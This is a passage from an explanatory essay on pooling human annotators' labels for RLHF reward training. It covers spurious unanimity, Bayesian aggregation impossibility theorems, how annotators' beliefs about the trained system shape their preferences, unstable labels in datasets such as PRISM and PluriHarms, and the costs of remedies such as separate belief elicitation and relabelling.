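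Coyne recommends the authority model for political controversies, including whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election. That question has a factual answer, but Coyne argues that refusing to give it raises questions of democratic legitimacy. The annotators then act as a "mini-legislature", which would vote again when it learned something new. A developer who instead multiplies the odds from the old vote by a likelihood ratio is guessing how the members would have responded, without their authority. If the guess and the new vote differ, the developer should use the new vote, so commuting is the wrong test. As with averaged labels, fixing the schedule in advance would stop anyone from exploiting the timing.

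Many instructions don't specify which role annotators should take. InstructGPT's annotators had to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne argues that this left them to guess whether to apply company policy, their own views or the community's. Labels given in different roles require different updates, but pooling the labels removes the information about which role each was given in.

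### Agreement for opposite reasons

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to sign a petition for a local vote on a new road. Response A encourages the user to sign, and response B advises against it. Of the two annotators, one supports the road and the other opposes it. Let F be the claim that residents would approve the road if they voted. The supporter thinks F is probably true and the opponent thinks it is probably false, so both want the vote because each thinks their side would probably win. The table gives each annotator's probability that they would choose A if they knew whether F was true.

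| | Supporter | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of F | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Wants A if | F is true | F is false |
| Preference for A at first | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| After a survey that favours F with a likelihood ratio of 4 | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Once F is certain | 1 | 0 |

The annotators agree on how the survey bears on F, so they share a likelihood for F. They do not share one for "A is better", because the survey multiplies the supporter's odds that A is better by 4 and divides the opponent's by 4. External Bayesianity therefore does not constrain how a developer pools their preferences.

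The logarithmic pool of those preferences does not show the split at all. The survey adds two bits to the supporter's log-odds and subtracts two from the opponent's, so their average does not change. Even after a survey with a likelihood ratio of 1,000, when the supporter's preference for A is 0.9999 and the opponent's is 0.009, the logarithmic pool is still 0.9. The linear pool falls to 0.50, but only if the developer asks both annotators again. A developer who kept only the original pooled 0.9 cannot detect the split.

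Keeping the two original labels separate would not reveal it either. Two supporters of the road who both gave F a probability of 0.9 would have given the same two labels, and both would be certain of A once F was established. To tell the two pairs of annotators apart, the developer has to know what each annotator believes about F and which response each would want if F were true and if it were false.

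With that information, the developer can pool beliefs and values separately. The logarithmic pool of the beliefs about F rises from 0.5 to 0.8 after the first survey, whether the developer pools before or after updating. Suppose the supporter gains 2 from response A if F is true and loses 2 if it is false, while the opponent, who cares less, loses 1 if F is true and gains 1 if it is false. The average value of A is +0.5 if F is true and −0.5 if it is false, so the survey raises A's expected value from 0 to 0.3. If both cared equally, the average would be zero whether or not F is true, and the developer would know that no survey about F could change A's expected value.

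Mongin (2015) calls this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity" in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997. In his example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to its fast-growing neighbour. Some want it because they hope it will sweep away the old way of life, others because they expect it to add a little convenience and leave that way of life intact. Mongin argues that an international organisation should not treat their unanimity as a case for building the bridge, because a bare preference is not a reason and the reasons behind these preferences contradict each other.

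This argument is strongest when annotators are giving evidence about which response is better. It is weaker when they are exercising authority to decide between responses. Mongin distinguishes preferring an option from deciding on it, and thinks spurious agreement is a problem for democratic decisions but not a fatal one. If a representative panel votes for A, it has chosen A whatever its members' reasons, at least until it votes again.

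### Pareto against a single group belief

A developer who pools annotators' beliefs with one rule and their values with another may end up rejecting a response that every annotator prefers. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*, prove that this can be ruled out only if one person dictates the group's beliefs. They assume that the belief rule respects unanimity and that the group's choices are Pareto optimal. Mongin describes a related theorem from 1995, in which the group must maximise expected utility. Yang's theorem also derives dictatorship from a Pareto condition, but it needs a requirement about learning, which Hylland and Zeckhauser's does not.

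Two plans show why. The first affects only the supporter, who gains 1 if F is true and loses 4 if it is false. The supporter expects to gain 0.5 and the opponent is indifferent, so Pareto requires the group to accept. If the group gives the supporter's interests any weight, accepting makes sense only if the group's probability for F is at least 0.8. The second plan affects only the opponent, who gains 1 if F is false and loses 4 if it is true. By the same reasoning, the group's probability for F must be at most 0.2. No single probability meets both conditions, so the group must either give one person's interests no weight or violate Pareto.

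Averaging the annotators' rewards avoids the contradiction because it never forms a group belief. If both annotators have stakes of 1 in the petition example, each expects a reward of 0.8 from A, so A wins with an average of 0.8. Once F is certain, the rewards are +1 and −1, which average 0. The developer could not have used the stored average to calculate this drop.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, instead weaken the Pareto condition. In their example, two gentlemen both want a duel because each is confident of winning. They argue that society need not endorse a choice based on contradictory beliefs, so they apply Pareto only to plans whose outcome probabilities everyone agrees on. They prove that the group's beliefs must then be a linear combination of the individuals' beliefs, and its values a linear combination of their values.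 This makes compromise between people possible again, but linear pooling of beliefs does not commute with updating.

Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, shows the drawback of this in a version of the duel. The first man values winning at 1 and dying at −5, while the second values winning at 1 and doesn't mind dying. Each gives himself a 0.85 chance of winning. Both then learn that the second man does not have the superior weapon he had mainly been counting on, and both still want to fight. The table shows the group's expected value for the duel after this news, with equal weights and the value of not fighting set at 0. Before the news, that value is about −0.75 under either rule.

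| How the group pools beliefs | Pool-then-update | Update-then-pool |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.08 | −0.19 |
| Logarithmic | 0.01 | 0.01 |

With the linear pool, whether the group favours the duel depends on whether it pools beliefs before or after updating. Dietrich proves that if group preferences must be the same whether people learn an event before or after aggregation, the group has to combine values linearly and beliefs logarithmically. The theorem also requires continuity and a Pareto condition that applies only when everyone has identical beliefs about everything. It does not cover questions with exactly two possibilities, such as F and its negation by themselves.

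The Pareto condition has to be that weak because people can agree on a probability for contradictory reasons too. In one of Dietrich's examples, everyone believes Brexit would harm the British economy, but some think government advisers correctly predicted the harm and others think the advisers wrongly denied it.

In another of Mongin's examples, agreement about a probability is misleading. Two people each draw a ball from an urn, replace it, and privately estimate the chance that the total number of white balls drawn is even. Suppose one ball in ten is white. A person who draws white knows that the total is even only if the other person also drew white, and so reports 0.1. An observer who hears 0.1 from both can infer that both drew white and that the total is certainly even. But the linear and logarithmic pools give 0.1, and the multiplicative pool gives 0.01. The preference version of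 external Bayesianity therefore has the same problem with private evidence, since a coherent group can still be wrong about what its members jointly know.

Letting people be vague about probabilities does not remove the conflict. Nakamura (2025) proves in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* that a planner who follows Pareto must still ignore someone unless there is a probability distribution that everyone finds most plausible. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) finds spurious unanimity even among people who share the same set of plausible beliefs. Pivato's *Bayesian social aggregation with accumulating evidence* offers a more promising condition for labelling, which is to apply Pareto only to preferences that remain stable in the long run as people learn. The agreement on the petition fails this test because it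 disappears once F is known.

### Beliefs about the system being trained

Annotators' beliefs about the AI system can also affect which behaviour they prefer. Someone who watches a simulated car take a fast route along a cliff may approve if they expect the trained car to drive perfectly, and prefer a slower inland route if they don't.

In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested this by changing what annotators believed about a self-driving car. One group first watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, with one clip in each pair showing faster driving and the other more cautious driving. Of 259 people, 146 passed the attention checks, and the researchers analysed 46 from each group.

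Annotators who had seen the crash preferred caution more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). Cliff's delta was 0.31, meaning that in a random pair with one person from each group, the one who saw the crash would be more cautious 31 percentage points more often than the reverse. The control group did not differ significantly from either group. The analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence, and a video could change people's confidence as well as their preferences. The crash might also have made people more worried about driving in general. The written comments are some evidence against this, since those who saw the crash described the car itself as less safe.

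Labels based on mistaken beliefs can make the trained system worse. In simulations on a small grid with cliffs, Dandekar and colleagues trained an agent that moved at random half the time. Its average score was −8.45 when the labels were based on the assumption that it made no errors, and −7.36 when they were based on its true error rate. But when the agent erred on a tenth of its moves, it did better with labels based on the assumption of no errors.

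Labels that mix beliefs with values go out of date when the system improves. If the car gets better at driving, an annotator who chose caution because the car seemed clumsy should now accept more speed, but one who simply dislikes speed should not.

### Unstable preferences and several acceptable answers

Updating a preference also presupposes that the annotator has one. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many labels don't reflect an existing preference, because people answer questions on which they have no opinion or form one from whatever the wording brings to mind. One annotator scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's controls 100 for harm, but rated a reworded version 0.

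In PRISM, a dataset of scored chatbot responses, the same person's scores for near-identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of cases. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, the figure for similar prompts was 36%, but some of those prompts differed in ways that should affect the rating. Among prompts with equivalent meanings, 29% of rating pairs differed by more than 15 points.

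The more consistent half of PluriHarms annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, and removing the inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This does not show that the new verdicts are better. Someone who rates almost everything near 100 will look consistent, so the filter may partly select for people who see harm in almost everything. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

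Choosing a single winning response can also misrepresent an annotator's stable view. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysian annotators to judge responses to 107 prompts about local issues. Three annotators saw each prompt and marked each of three responses as acceptable or not. On 79% of prompts, a majority accepted more than one response. For example, 1957 and 1963 can both be acceptable answers to when Malaysia became independent, depending on whether the question refers to the Federation of Malaya or the larger country formed later.

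The 79% is weaker evidence of shared perspectives than it seems. Annotators accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had accepted responses at random at that rate, a majority would have accepted at least two responses on about 80% of prompts. The written reasons that Chua and colleagues collected are better evidence, because some give coherent local or practical grounds for accepting a response that would have lost the vote.

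The pooling rules in this field assume that exactly one option is true, so the probabilities sum to one, but more than one answer can be acceptable. Suppose annotators give A and B each a 0.9 chance of being acceptable, then learn something that favours A's acceptability with a likelihood ratio of 4 and has no bearing on B. A should rise to 0.97 and B should stay at 0.9. A developer who had converted these into a choice between A and B, at 0.5 each, would move A to 0.8 and B to 0.2, though no annotator has become less confident that B is acceptable. Treating each response's acceptability as a separate yes/no question avoids this error, and the logarithmic pool and the median then commute with updating on each question.

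### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to ask for beliefs and values separately. For one fact, each annotator then gives three answers instead of one: how likely the fact is, which response they want if it is true, and which they want if it is false. Each further fact doubles the number of cases, so five facts require 32 conditional choices. The developer also has to know in advance which facts will matter. Asking annotators for written reasons is more flexible, and Chua and colleagues collected one for each of 963 ratings. But someone has to interpret the reasons, and people who construct a preference on the spot may construct the reason for it too. Coyne proposes separate pipelines for qualities such as accuracy and offensiveness, each with suitable annotators and instructions. This uses more computation, and the developer must still decide how to weigh the qualities when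 they conflict.

Relabelling after annotators learn a new fact would expose the split over the petition without asking about their beliefs. It would also capture changes in what they want. The developer has to identify the affected items, pay to have them labelled again and, ideally, find the same annotators. Some annotators should repeat the task without hearing the new fact, because answers as unstable as those in PRISM will change anyway. For beliefs about the system itself, Dandekar and colleagues suggest showing annotators its current behaviour before they choose. The only extra step is running the system, but a developer could steer the labels by hiding its failures, so the examples need to be representative.

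Storing unpooled labels takes little space, since an annotator code and a label are tiny compared with the text they refer to. The greater risk is to privacy, because one person's linked answers about politics, religion or health could identify them. Separate labels let the developer reweight annotators and follow up with the relevant ones, but two stored figures of 0.9 don't show why each annotator chose that number. A developer with a small budget could therefore store every label separately, ask for reasons on a sample of items, and relabel when a new fact bears on those reasons. If each annotator had written one sentence about how they expected the vote to go and whether they wanted the road, the developer would have seen the disagreement before anyone ran a survey.
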